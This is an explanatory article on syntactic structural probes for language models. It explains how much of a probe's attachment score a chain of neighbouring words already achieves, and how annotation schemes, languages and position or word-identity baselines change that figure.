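# Linear-tree baselines for syntactic probes: how much of a probe score is syntax

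## How a distance probe turns word vectors into a scored tree

A syntactic probe is a small supervised model trained to recover the grammatical structure of a sentence from the internal states of a language model. Researchers score it by how closely the recovered structure agrees with the one linguists have assigned to the same sentence. Since 2019, high agreement has served as evidence that language models build something like a parse of the text they process, although their training includes no grammar. A linear-tree baseline checks that evidence. It is the score of a chain that joins each word to the next, which can be drawn without a model or any grammar. On English newspaper text, the chain matches about half of the linguists' annotation.

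### Word vectors, dependency trees and probes

A language model represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. It splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector. A stack of layers then computes new vectors that depend more and more on the surrounding tokens, so "flight" has different vectors in different sentences. BERT, a Google model from 2018, comes in a base version with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector and a large version with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector. ELMo, from earlier the same year, also has 1,024 numbers per vector, but its layers are recurrent, meaning they process the sentence one word at a time. Both models learned by predicting words from their context in large amounts of plain text.

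The probe's tree is compared with a linguistic dependency tree, which joins every word except one, the root, to a single other word, its head. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) analyses the sentence "Book me the morning flight". The root, "book", is the head of "me" and "flight", and "flight" is the head of "the" and "morning", so four edges join the five words. The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them, and it can differ a good deal from their distance in the sentence. "Me" and "the" are adjacent in the sentence, but the path between them runs through "book" and "flight" and is three edges long.

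A treebank is a corpus of sentences with such trees, called gold trees because they serve as the answer key. Annotators may draw the trees by hand or correct a parser's output, or a program may convert them from an older kind of annotation. The Penn Treebank, the usual test corpus for English, has phrase-structure annotation for its Wall Street Journal articles, which is converted to dependency trees using a set of rules that picks the heads. Jurafsky and Martin point out that trees made this way never have crossing edges and are therefore wrong for the occasional sentence that needs them. Universal Dependencies, a newer project with almost 200 treebanks in more than 100 languages, has its own conventions about which word is the head of which.

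Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes how probing generally works. Researchers collect a trained model's vectors for some annotated text, then train a second model to predict the annotation from the vectors. If the predictions are good, they conclude that the vectors carry information about the annotated property. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) summarises the argument for syntax as the claim that a model implicitly encodes syntax if its vectors support a good probe. The paper also says that a probe differs from a parser mainly in the researcher's intent. This leaves the argument vulnerable, because a powerful enough probe could learn to parse by itself from any vectors that identify the words and their order, and its score would then reflect what the probe had learned rather than syntax encoded in the vectors.

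### From vectors to distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, met this difficulty by giving the probe very little to work with. Their structural probe does not predict edges or heads. It predicts how far apart any two words are in the tree, and its only means of doing so is a linear map, a matrix B that multiplies the vectors. For words i and j with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ at some layer, the predicted tree distance is

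‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

To predict the distance between two words, the probe subtracts one word's vector from the other's, multiplies the difference by B, squares the entries of the result and adds them up. The prediction depends only on the two vectors and B, which is the same for every pair of words in every sentence.

Training consists of finding the B that makes these numbers agree with the gold trees. Hewitt and Manning minimise

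Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | dₛ(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

where s runs over the training sentences, |s| is the number of words in a sentence and dₛ(i, j) is the gold tree distance. Dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating the sum. The language model's vectors stay fixed throughout, and only B changes. Each layer has its own vectors and so needs its own probe; the headline figure for a model is normally that of its best layer.

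The inner sum covers all pairs of words. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs but only 19 edges, so 90% of the targets are distances between words that no edge joins. The probe therefore has to fit the shape of the whole tree, which is much harder than telling edges from non-edges.

For BERT-large, a square B contains just over a million numbers, but the probe needs far fewer. Hewitt and Manning tried giving B fewer rows, so that it mapped the vectors into a smaller space, and found no further gain in accuracy beyond 64 or 128 dimensions. The information the probe uses therefore takes up a small part of the space, as one would expect if the vectors also encode a word's meaning and much else.

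Hewitt and Manning squared the distance in the formula because it worked better, and they left the reason open. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave a mathematical reason in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. Unsquared distances cannot reproduce trees in general, and they fail for the example sentence. "Flight" is one edge away from "book", from "the" and from "morning", and any two of those three words are two edges apart. With unsquared distances, "flight" would have to lie exactly halfway between "book" and "the", and also exactly halfway between "book" and "morning". That would put "the" and "morning" on the same point, when they should be two apart.

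Squared distances avoid the problem. We can give each edge of the tree its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and place the dependent one unit from its head in that direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between any two words then equals the number of edges between them. This works for every tree, and a tree of n words needs only n − 1 dimensions. Actual vectors only approximate this arrangement. For BERT-large, Coenen and colleagues found that the average squared length of an edge, which should be 1, ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation.

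### From distances to a tree and a score

Hewitt and Manning turn the predicted distances between words into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, which joins all the words with the smallest total distance. The usual method is Prim's algorithm, which *Derivational Probing* (2025) describes as greedy. It starts from one word and keeps adding the shortest edge that connects a new word to the tree.

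Suppose a probe predicts the following squared distances for "Book me the morning flight". The predictions are invented for illustration, and the gold tree distances are in brackets.

| | me | the | morning | flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **book** | 0.9 (1) | 2.3 (2) | 2.6 (2) | 1.6 (1) |
| **me** | | 2.7 (3) | 2.9 (3) | 2.2 (2) |
| **the** | | | 1.1 (2) | 1.3 (1) |
| **morning** | | | | 0.8 (1) |

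The word nearest to "book" is "me", at a distance of 0.9, so the tree begins with the edge book–me. The shortest edge to a new word is then book–flight, at 1.6, and after that morning–flight, at 0.8. The last word, "the", is 1.3 from "flight" and 1.1 from "morning", so the algorithm wrongly attaches it to "morning". The finished tree contains three of the four gold edges and scores 75%.

This percentage is the undirected unlabelled attachment score, or UUAS. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, write it for a whole corpus as

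UUAS = Σₛ |Eₛ ∩ Êₛ| / Σₛ |Eₛ|

where Eₛ is the set of gold edges in sentence s and Êₛ the set of predicted ones. The division comes after the sums, so every edge counts once and long sentences weigh more than short ones. Evaluators leave out punctuation, and they also leave out the mark that designates the root, since it does not join two words. By the count of Vigneaux and colleagues, the test section of the Penn Treebank then has 47,332 edges to find.

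UUAS depends only on which edges are in the predicted tree. In the table, the predicted distance for book–flight is off by 0.6, but the tree still includes that edge. It leaves out the edge between "the" and "flight" because a competing edge has a predicted distance just 0.2 shorter. Training instead minimizes the error in the distances themselves. The loss for this sentence, counting each pair in both orders, is 7.2 divided by 25, or about 0.29. A loss of zero would guarantee the right tree, but two probes with the same small loss can produce trees of different quality.

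The score is undirected and unlabelled, so a tree gets full credit for joining "morning" to "flight" whichever word is the head and whether the relation is that of a modifier or a subject. The distances could not determine the direction or the label anyway. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) notes that they are not designed to represent the presence of a dependency together with its type and direction. Hewitt and Manning trained a separate probe for depth, in which the squared length of a word's transformed vector approximates its number of edges from the root. The deeper of two joined words is then the dependent.

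They reported a second metric for the distance probe, the distance Spearman (DSpr). For each word, they computed the rank correlation between the predicted and true distances to the other words in the sentence. They then averaged these correlations within each sentence length, and averaged the results across lengths from 5 to 50 words.

### The 2019 results and what the authors claimed

On the test section of the Penn Treebank, Hewitt and Manning obtained these scores:

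| Model and layer | UUAS | DSpr |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |

At a score of 82.5, a 20-word sentence has on average about three wrong edges out of 19. Hewitt and Manning granted that a deep neural network in place of B would almost certainly parse better. They were surprised that a single linear map could score this well on vectors from models that had never been given a tree as input.

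Newer models have not scored higher. Vigneaux and colleagues trained 64-dimensional probes on five models, and the oldest, BERT-base, had the highest UUAS at 81.5. DeBERTa-v3-base reached 78.8, GPT-J-6B 78.3, GPT-2 77.6 and ModernBERT 76.2. They measured on the development section and at more points inside the network, so their 81.5 does not replace the 79.8 from 2019. GPT-J has about fifty times as many parameters as BERT-base but scores about three points lower, which makes UUAS a doubtful measure of a model's grammatical ability.

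The score also depends on the treebank. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports peak scores between 56 and 67 UUAS for 13 probes on an English Universal Dependencies treebank. The models, the texts and the rules for drawing edges all differ from those of 2019. In the phrase "flight through Denver", the Penn conversion joins "flight" to "through" and "through" to "Denver". Universal Dependencies joins "flight" directly to "Denver" and attaches "through" to "Denver". A probe that reproduced one analysis perfectly would get only one of the two edges right when scored against the other.

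Hewitt and Manning argued from their scores that in BERT and ELMo there is a single way of measuring distance, "a global property of the space", under which squared distance approximates tree distance for all sentences. This claim is stronger than saying that the vectors identify each word's head, since a model could encode every head without the distances between all other pairs of words matching their tree distances. The loss is computed over all pairs, so it tests the stronger claim, and the evidence for that claim is fairly direct.

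"A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations" claims that capturing most aspects of its annotation scheme "implies an understanding of English syntactic structure". That conclusion does not follow from a count of edges alone, because UUAS gives the easy edge between "morning" and "flight" the same credit as an edge that spans a whole clause.

They were careful on other points, saying that they had tested a very strict notion of syntactic structure and not syntactic knowledge in a broad sense. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion post from Stanford NLP, replaces the question of whether a model has learned syntax with the "proxy question" of whether the model encodes syntax in a form that this probe can extract. They also did not show that BERT uses the distances when it predicts words. Belinkov treats this gap as a main limitation of probing in general, and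 in 2026 Vigneaux and colleagues still described the use of the encoding as unproven.

Later writers have often dropped the qualifications. The survey *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states as a finding that the relative positions of BERT's vectors represent parse trees. Researchers now also use UUAS to judge new methods. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) describes a method for feeding parse trees into Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and cites higher UUAS in the lower and upper layers as evidence that the method changes the models' geometry in a way consistent with syntax. This comparison is safer than reading a single score by itself because the treebank and the probe stay the same across versions of each model, but it doesn't show which edges account for the rise.

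A probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. UUAS should not be measured from zero, because a method that ignores grammar can still find gold edges. In "Book me the morning flight", linking each word to the next recovers two of the four gold edges, while the imaginary probe recovers three. On the Penn Treebank, this method scores 48.9 and BERT-large scores 82.5.

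## Why a chain of neighbouring words matches about half of a dependency tree

Hewitt and Manning included this chain, the linear tree, among their baselines as LINEAR (other papers call it Path). They reasoned that any model that encodes word positions should be able to match it, so 48.9 is a low bar for a language model. The score is still strikingly high for a tree that ignores what the words are, because of the structure of the gold trees.

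### The score equals the adjacency share

The linear distance between words i and j is |i − j|, so neighbours are at distance 1. A sentence of n words has n − 1 pairs of neighbours, and the linear tree consists of exactly those pairs. It therefore contains every gold edge that joins two neighbours and no other gold edge. In the notation of the UUAS formula,

UUAS(linear tree) = Σₛ |{(i, j) ∈ Eₛ : |i − j| = 1}| / Σₛ |Eₛ|

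The right-hand side is the adjacency share, the proportion of gold edges that join neighbouring words. The linear tree's score therefore measures a property of the treebank. In the test section of the Penn Treebank, about 23,000 of the 47,332 gold edges (48.9%) join neighbours.

The identity also shows why the score stays below 100. A word has at most two neighbours, so the linear tree misses at least one edge of any word that has three or more. In "Book me the morning flight", the word "flight" has three edges but only one neighbour, because it comes last, so the linear tree misses two of its edges. The linear tree scores 100 only when the gold tree is a chain that links the words in sentence order.

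Evaluators leave punctuation out of UUAS, but the linear tree's score can depend on whether they remove it before or after linking neighbouring words. In "He left, smiling", the gold tree joins "left" to "he" and to "smiling". If we delete the comma first, "left" and "smiling" become neighbours and the linear tree matches both edges. If we link all the tokens first and then discard the edges that touch the comma, it matches only one. Deleting first never gives a lower score, because words that were already neighbours stay neighbours.

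The documentation of *structural-probes*, the code that Hewitt and Manning released, does not show which method produced the 48.9. The program builds spanning trees from both the gold and the predicted distances, and it needs part-of-speech tags for evaluation, which it could use to recognise punctuation. The documented model types include two of the other baselines from 2019 but not the linear tree. Researchers comparing a new probe with the linear tree should therefore recompute the baseline, treating punctuation as they do for the probe, instead of copying a published figure.

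### What chance would give

*A Reappraisal of Dependency Length Minimization as a Linguistic Universal* (Yadav, Mittal and Husain, 2022) uses Prüfer codes to sample trees on n words at random, with every possible tree equally likely. A Prüfer code is a list of n − 2 whole numbers between 1 and n, and each list corresponds to exactly one tree. There are therefore nⁿ⁻² trees on n words, or about 2.6 × 10²³ for a 20-word sentence.

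We do not need to list them to find the chance that a random tree contains a particular edge. Every tree has n − 1 edges, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of words, and the draw favours no pair over another. The probability for any one pair is

(n − 1) / (n(n − 1)/2) = 2/n

A random tree therefore contains each gold edge with probability 2/n, so its expected UUAS is also 2/n, whatever the gold tree's shape. For 20 words that is 10%, about a fifth of the linear tree's score on the Penn Treebank. For the five words of "Book me the morning flight" it is 40%, so the linear tree's 50% (two edges out of four) is hardly better than chance. This is why high scores on very short sentences mean little.

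However, most of these random trees don't resemble a parse. If we draw each edge as an arc above the sentence, the arcs of a random tree cross in many places, whereas those of a real parse rarely cross. Yadav and colleagues therefore keep only random trees with as many crossings as the real tree they are compared with.

A ban on crossings has a large effect on neighbours. A long arc shuts in the words beneath it, and these can then link only to one another or to the two ends of the arc, which forces many short edges. We can count how many. Among all non-crossing trees on n words, the share that join a given pair of neighbours is

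2(2n − 1) / (3(3n − 4))

For three words the formula gives 2/3, which is easy to check because there are three possible trees and each leaves out one of the three pairs. For 20 words the formula gives 46%, and the value falls towards 44% as sentences grow longer.

If every sentence had 20 words and a randomly chosen non-crossing tree, the linear tree would score about 46. On the Penn Treebank, where the conversion never produces crossing edges, it scores 48.9. The absence of crossings alone can therefore explain most of the gap between 48.9 and the 10 expected from a uniform draw over all trees. That uniform draw is too weak a baseline for a syntactic probe, because a method can score several times higher just by preferring neighbouring words.

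### Why related words stand close together

Ferrer i Cancho has argued that crossings are rare because word orders with short dependencies have few of them. Many linguists think that languages keep dependency length, the linear distance between a head and its dependent, short. Under this hypothesis, called dependency length minimisation, speakers prefer the word order with shorter dependencies when they have a choice, and grammars tend not to require long ones. For example, an English speaker can say "she gave up the search for her keys" or "she gave the search for her keys up". The second order puts "up" six words after "gave" and sounds worse.

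Futrell, Mahowald and Gibson (2015) ran the largest early test, in *Large-scale evidence of dependency length minimization in 37 languages*. They took the gold trees of real sentences and scrambled the word order while keeping the trees. Starting at the root, their program puts a head and its dependents in random order, then does the same for each dependent, so that no dependencies cross in the new order. They made 100 such orders for every sentence and compared their total dependency length with the original's.

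Real sentences had shorter dependencies than randomly ordered ones in all 37 languages, and the difference grew with sentence length. In 12-word English sentences, the dependency lengths add up to 20.7 on average, compared with 28.4 in random order. A stricter comparison used artificial languages that each ordered subjects, objects and other dependents consistently, because real languages have such rules. Real dependencies were still shorter in every language, although the difference was not statistically significant in Telugu, whose corpus was small and had no long sentences.

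Liu did similar work on 20 languages in 2008. In *Response to Liu, Xu, and Liang* (2015), Futrell and colleagues admitted that they should have acknowledged it, but maintained that their baselines added new evidence because they dealt with word order preferences.

The total length of a tree's edges sets a minimum for the share that join neighbouring words. A 12-word sentence has 11 edges, each at least one position long, so the total is 11 if every edge joins neighbours. Each edge between words that are not neighbours adds at least one to that total. In Arabic the average total is 16.4, which is 5.4 more than 11, so on average at most 5.4 of the 11 edges can be longer than one position, and at least 51% must join neighbours. For English the same calculation gives a minimum of only 12%, because the 9.7 extra positions could be spread over nearly all the edges. Short dependencies therefore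 make a high adjacency share likely but do not determine its value.

The usual explanation for short dependencies is limited memory, since a reader has to keep the first of two related words in mind until the second arrives. *Syntactic Complexity Phenomena Are Better Explained Without Empty Elements Mediating Long‐Distance Dependencies* summarises one version, the Dependency Locality Theory, in which two words become harder to connect as the distance between them grows. The evidence includes slower reading in English and brain activity in people listening to stories. *Universals of word order reflect optimization of grammars for efficient communication* offers a different kind of support. It used neural networks to search for grammars that make communication efficient, and all of the optimised grammars also had shorter distances between related words than baseline grammars.

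Yadav and colleagues suggest that dependencies are harder to process when more heads, rather than more words, come between the two connected words, because each head requires the reader to build more structure before completing the dependency. In sentences of up to 12 words from 54 languages, they found that a limit on intervening heads, together with general properties of the trees such as how many dependents a head has, could explain why dependencies are short. Either account helps explain why the linear tree matches many dependencies, since neighbouring words have no words or heads between them.

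### An old baseline from unsupervised parsing

Researchers in unsupervised parsing compared their methods with the linear tree long before structural probes existed. An unsupervised parser infers dependency trees from plain sentences, and researchers use gold trees only to score the result. *Corpus-Based Induction of Syntactic Structure* (Klein and Manning, 2004) compared several of these parsers on the Wall Street Journal text of the Penn Treebank.

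| Method | Edges found, ignoring direction (%) |
|---|---|
| Paskin's model of word pairs | 39.7 |
| Random tree | 41.7 |
| Model of word classes, after Carroll and Charniak | 44.7 |
| Linear tree | 53.2 |
| Klein and Manning's own model | 54.4 |

Paskin trained his model on more than 30 million words, but it did worse than random trees. Klein and Manning attributed this to the model linking words that often occur together, such as "congress" and "bill", whether or not one depended on the other. Their random trees scored much higher than 2/n partly because their edges could not cross.

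Klein and Manning's model beat the linear tree by only 1.2 points on the full text. On sentences of up to ten words it scored 63.7 to the linear tree's 56.7, and they believed it was the first published system to beat linking neighbouring words. The model also favoured nearby words from the start, because they began its training with a guess in which words attached roughly in inverse proportion to their distance. Futrell and colleagues note that by 2015 most leading systems for inferring grammars from text had a similar bias, and that it greatly improved their results.

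The 53.2 from 2004 and the 48.9 from 2019 are scores for the same linear tree, but the gold trees and the scoring differed. Klein and Manning used the whole Wall Street Journal portion, with a different set of rules for picking heads, and counted the link between the root word and an artificial ROOT symbol as an edge. That link alone changed the score on the short sentences, where they tested two linear trees, one with the first word as root and one with the last. Both trees join the same pairs of words, but one scored 55.9 and the other 56.7.

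They also reported scores that take direction into account, which are much lower for the linear tree. On the short English sentences, the better of the two chains drops from 56.7 to 33.6, because all of its edges point the same way and many gold edges point the other way. UUAS ignores direction, so it counts an edge between the right two words as correct whichever way it points.

Klein and Manning had good reason to ignore direction, since linguists disagree about whether "will" or "leave" is the head in "will leave", and an undirected score counts either answer as correct. But the score still depends on which words are joined, and linguists sometimes disagree about that too.

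### The annotation scheme changes the baseline

In "The keys to the cabinet are big", as in "flight through Denver", Universal Dependencies (UD) treats the preposition differently from Stanford Dependencies, the scheme that Hewitt and Manning used for the Penn Treebank. UD joins "keys" directly to "cabinet", while Stanford Dependencies joins "keys" to "to". The two analyses agree on everything else, including the edge between "keys" and "big".

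| Pair of words | Linear distance | UD | Stanford Dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The–keys | 1 | edge | edge |
| keys–to | 1 | | edge |
| keys–cabinet | 3 | edge | |
| to–cabinet | 2 | edge | edge |
| the–cabinet | 1 | edge | edge |
| keys–big | 5 | edge | edge |
| are–big | 1 | edge | edge |

The linear tree matches three of the six UD edges (50%) and four of the six Stanford edges (67%). The sentence and the linear tree are the same in both cases, and the scores differ only because UD and Stanford use a different convention for prepositions.

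The linear tree matches some sentences more closely. *A New Statistical Parser Based on Bigram Lexical Dependencies*, a 1996 paper on supervised parsing, describes English as "largely right-branching and head-initial", meaning that heads tend to come before their dependents. Its example is "John likes to go to University of Pennsylvania", where every edge in the paper's analysis joins neighbouring words, so the linear tree matches all seven. Stanford Dependencies joins "likes" directly to "go", which reduces the match to six edges. UD also joins "go" to "University" and "University" to "Pennsylvania", which reduces it to four.

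The effect is visible in whole treebanks. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) reports a score of 41.5 for the linear tree on English UD trees, 7.4 points below the Penn figure. When a preposition comes directly after the word it modifies, as in "keys to", the linear tree matches one fewer edge under the UD analysis. About 8% of the words in a commonly used English UD treebank are prepositions or similar words, so this convention could explain much of the gap. The texts also differ, and nobody seems to have separated the two causes.

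That 8% comes from *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020), which compares UD with Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), a version of the same treebanks that makes prepositions, auxiliaries and other function words into heads. In SUD, "are" is the root of the example sentence and "keys" attaches to it. The linear tree again matches four of the six edges.

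Across 13 languages, switching from UD to SUD shortened the average dependency from 3.14 to 3.00 positions. It also made the trees taller, increasing the longest path from the root from 4.20 to 5.91 edges on average. Both changes result from how the two schemes treat function words. UD attaches many edges to each noun and verb, and at most two of those edges can connect it to neighbouring words. SUD spreads the same number of edges over more words, so more of them can be short.

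Japanese changed the most, with the average dependency shortening from 2.49 positions to 2.08. A quarter of the words in its treebank are postpositions, which function like prepositions but follow the noun. Turkish, which often uses noun or verb endings instead, went only from 2.21 to 2.12. How a treebank divides text into words also matters. The Korean treebank partly merges function words with neighbouring content words, so the two schemes differ little and the average barely changed.

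Kulmizev and colleagues then trained structural probes on both versions and scored them with the unlabelled attachment score, which is like UUAS but also requires each edge to have the right direction. They got the directions by combining the distance probe with the depth probe. On multilingual BERT's vectors, probes trained on UD scored about three points higher than those trained on SUD at layer 7, and four points higher with a weighted average of all layers. The UD advantage was ten points or more in Italian and Japanese, but SUD probes scored higher in some layers for Basque and Turkish.

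The data give a lot of support to the idea that UD's advantage comes from the shape of the trees, rather than from language models representing syntax in the UD way. The advantage was larger in languages whose trees grew more in height from UD to SUD, with a correlation of 0.82. Differences in average dependency length did not correlate significantly with the advantage. SUD trees are not harder to predict in general, since full parsers trained on the two versions scored 89.9 and 89.6.

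Kulmizev and colleagues did not score the linear tree. If SUD raises the linear tree's score, as it does for the example sentence and as the shorter dependencies suggest, then the probe's lead over the baseline shrinks because the probe scores lower and the baseline scores higher. A researcher could then report much more or much less syntax in the same vectors by changing only the annotation.

### The linear tree in eleven languages

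Chi and colleagues trained a separate structural probe for each of 11 languages on multilingual BERT, a version of BERT-base trained on text in 104 languages. They used UD trees for every language, which removes the largest differences in annotation. The last two columns below compare their scores for the probe and the linear tree. The share of the gap closed is the probe's score minus the linear tree's score, divided by a perfect score minus the linear tree's score.

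| Language | Linear tree | Probe | Difference | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 57.1 | 72.8 | 15.7 | 37% |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 74.4 | 19.2 | 43% |
| Persian | 52.6 | 70.7 | 18.1 | 38% |
| Finnish | 50.1 | 76.3 | 26.2 | 53% |
| Latvian | 47.0 | 77.1 | 30.1 | 57% |
| French | 46.4 | 81.3 | 34.9 | 65% |
| Czech | 45.4 | 83.7 | 38.3 | 70% |
| Spanish | 44.6 | 79.4 | 34.8 | 63% |
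| Chinese | 44.2 | 66.3 | 22.1 | 40% |
| German | 42.8 | 83.4 | 40.6 | 71% |
| English | 41.5 | 80.1 | 38.6 | 66% |

The linear tree averages 47.9. In eight of the eleven languages, it scores within five points of the 46% it would score on random non-crossing trees of 20 words. English, the most heavily probed language, has the lowest adjacency share, so a raw score of 75 would be a larger improvement over the linear tree in English than in Arabic.

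Average dependency length is a poor guide to these figures, so researchers need to count the share of edges that join neighbouring words directly. In the 12-word sentences of Futrell and colleagues, total dependency length is 16.4 in Arabic, 24.0 in German and 24.6 in Persian, yet the linear tree scores almost ten points higher in Persian than in German. Persian usually puts the verb at the end, often far from its subject, and a few very long edges can raise the total without much effect on the share that join neighbours. Arabic has the highest adjacency share in the table, but it also has the longest average dependency, at 4.17 positions, of the 13 languages in the UD treebanks of Kulmizev and colleagues.

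Subtracting the linear-tree baseline can reverse a comparison between languages. By raw UUAS, multilingual BERT seems to represent Arabic syntax better than Chinese, with 72.8 against 66.3. But the linear tree scores 57.1 in Arabic, so the probe adds 15.7 points there and 22.1 in Chinese. Chi and colleagues report the same two figures as gains over the stronger of two baselines, the linear tree and a randomly initialised network. The linear tree is stronger in Arabic, Indonesian, Persian and Chinese. The random network is stronger in the other seven languages, so the gains reported for them are smaller than the differences in the table.

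Subtraction is also biased, because the probe has less room to improve in a language with a high adjacency share. The last column corrects for this, and there Chinese leads Arabic by only 40% to 37%. The probe probably does about equally well in the two languages, and Arabic's 6.5-point lead in raw UUAS probably arises because its gold trees join more neighbouring words.

Subtracting the linear-tree score makes other contrasts larger. Chi and colleagues observed that the probe does better in what they call the Western European languages, in which they include Czech. It averages 81.6 in those five languages and 72.9 in the other six, a lead of 8.7 points. The linear tree averages only 44.1 in the five, against 51.0 in the six, so the lead grows to 15.5 points when scores are measured relative to it. The raw scores understate the lead by almost half because the languages where the probe improves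 least on the baseline are mostly those where the baseline is highest.

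## What position, word identity and random networks add to the chain

A structural probe trained on a language model's vectors has more information available than the linear tree does. The vectors usually contain each word's position, its identity and something about the words around it, and a network can supply all of this before it has learned any grammar. Several of the baselines that researchers have built from this information score higher than the linear tree.

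### A vector that carries only position

Suppose the vector for word i consists of i ones followed by zeros. In a five-word sentence, the second word then has the vector (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the fifth has (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Their difference has three entries of size 1, so the squared distance between them is 3, which is also their linear distance. In general,

‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² = |i − j|

Adjacent words are at distance 1 and all other pairs are at distance 2 or more, so the minimum spanning tree is the linear tree. The matrix B can simply be the identity. On the Penn Treebank, such a probe would score 48.9, even though the vectors contain no information about the words.

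A single number per word also works. If the vector for word i is i itself, the squared distance between words i and j is (i − j)². Words three positions apart are then at distance 9 instead of 3, but predicted distance still increases with linear distance, so the spanning tree and the ranking of the distances stay the same. Any other position code works if a linear map can turn it into one of these two.

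BERT and GPT-2 add a learned position code to each token's vector before the first layer. ModernBERT and GPT-J use position only inside attention, the step in which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens, so position affects their token vectors indirectly. A model with no position codes can still learn to track position if it reads from left to right. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) describes such models as "counting" the previous tokens.

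Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, used a linear map to predict each word's position from its last-layer vector in RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design. The predictions accounted for 68% of the variation in position, compared with 3% for a RoBERTa trained without position codes. That still leaves typical errors of a few words in sentences of up to 30 words, so the predicted position, a single coordinate, would often put neighbours in the wrong order. A structural probe can combine many coordinates and use a better layer, but real vectors encode position less cleanly than the two codes above.

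### Word identity and untrained context

Hewitt and Manning compared the linear tree with three baselines built from ELMo's starting vectors, which depend only on a word's spelling. The last column below shows how often their depth probe identified the root.

| Vectors | What they contain | UUAS | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear tree | position | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMO0 | word identity | 26.8 | 54.3 |
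| DECAY0 | word identity, averaged over nearby words | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| PROJ0 | word identity, mixed by an untrained network | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | word identity, mixed by a trained network | 77.0 | 86.5 |

ELMO0 consists of the starting vectors, which contain no information about position, and "flight" has the same vector in every sentence. Its score of 26.8 is still well above the 10 expected from a random tree on 20 words, probably because the probe learns which kinds of words tend to be joined, such as determiners and nouns. Repeated words lower the score. Two occurrences of "the" have identical vectors, so their predicted distance is zero for every B, and the spanning tree joins them. A sentence with three occurrences of "the" loses two edges this way, since determiners almost never depend on one another.

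Word identity is much more useful for finding the root. The depth probe can learn that verbs are often roots, whereas the linear tree uses the first word as the root, which is rarely correct in English.

For DECAY0, Hewitt and Manning replaced each word's vector with a weighted average of all the starting vectors in the sentence, giving a word d positions away the weight 1/2ᵈ. This brings in position without any explicit code, because neighbours average over nearly the same words. If the words of a long sentence had starting vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another, the squared distance between the averages for words two positions apart would be 2.25 times that for neighbours, away from the ends of the sentence. For words three positions apart, it would be 3.25 times that for neighbours. The spanning tree would again be the linear tree. Real word vectors are not at right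 angles, and the differences between them give the probe extra information, but DECAY0 beats the linear tree by only 2.8 points.

PROJ0 passes the starting vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights, the same size as ELMo's. The layer reads the sentence in both directions, so each word's output vector depends on the whole sentence. PROJ0 scores 10.9 points more than the linear tree, which is almost two fifths of the 28.1-point lead that ELMo's trained layer has over the linear tree. BERT-large leads the linear tree by 33.6 points and leads PROJ0 by 22.7.

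The probe is responsible for some of PROJ0's score, because it learns from the gold trees of the training section. A random layer has not been trained to represent determiners, but if its output encodes that a determiner stands two words to the left, the probe can learn to use that. Hewitt and Manning argued from ELMO0 and DECAY0 that their probe cannot simply "learn to parse" from any informative vectors. PROJ0 fits this claim less well. They examined PROJ0's trees and reported "mostly simple deviations from linearity", but illustrated this with only one sentence. A count of the edges that PROJ0 gets right and the linear tree misses would be better evidence.

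### The majority tree and word vectors with position codes

Two further baselines fall between the linear tree and a random network. The majority tree uses word position and sentence length. For each length, we count how often the training trees join each pair of positions, then take the spanning tree with the highest total count. In three-word phrases like "the red car", the first and second words are each joined to the third. If the training set consists of such phrases, the majority tree for length three contains exactly those two edges, while the linear tree contains only one of them.

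The majority tree can't do worse than the linear tree on the sentences used for counting, since the linear tree is one of the candidates. An edge between two distant positions replaces one between neighbours only if it occurs more often than one of the neighbouring pairs it spans. Neighbouring pairs account for about half of all edges in English newspaper text, and the rest are spread over many distances, so the majority tree probably gains little over the linear tree on such text. The majority tree can vary with sentence length, which is an advantage over a probe given only position codes, because that probe must assign positions 3 and 4 the same distance in every sentence.

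The other baseline adds a position code to a static word vector, meaning one that is the same in every sentence. If B keeps the two parts at right angles, the predicted distance is simply a sum:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (distance between the words) + (distance between the positions)

This is enough for some real grammar. Suppose B places "the" at 0, "car" at 1 and "red" at 2 on a line, and uses the code of ones and zeros for position. In "the red car", the predicted distances are

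- the–red: 4 + 1 = 5
- red–car: 1 + 1 = 2
- the–car: 1 + 2 = 3

The spanning tree correctly joins both "red" and "the" to "car". The probe links "the" to "car" across the adjective, although neither vector it compares contains information about the words in between.

The same arithmetic fails for "The keys to the cabinet are big". "Cabinet" is two positions from "big" and "keys" is five, and the static vectors of the two nouns do little to favor the more distant one, so the probe will probably join "big" to "cabinet". It can find the right edge only if the vectors reflect the phrase that separates "keys" from "big". A trained model's score is therefore better evidence for syntax if its gains over this baseline are mostly on edges of that kind rather than on determiners and adjectives.

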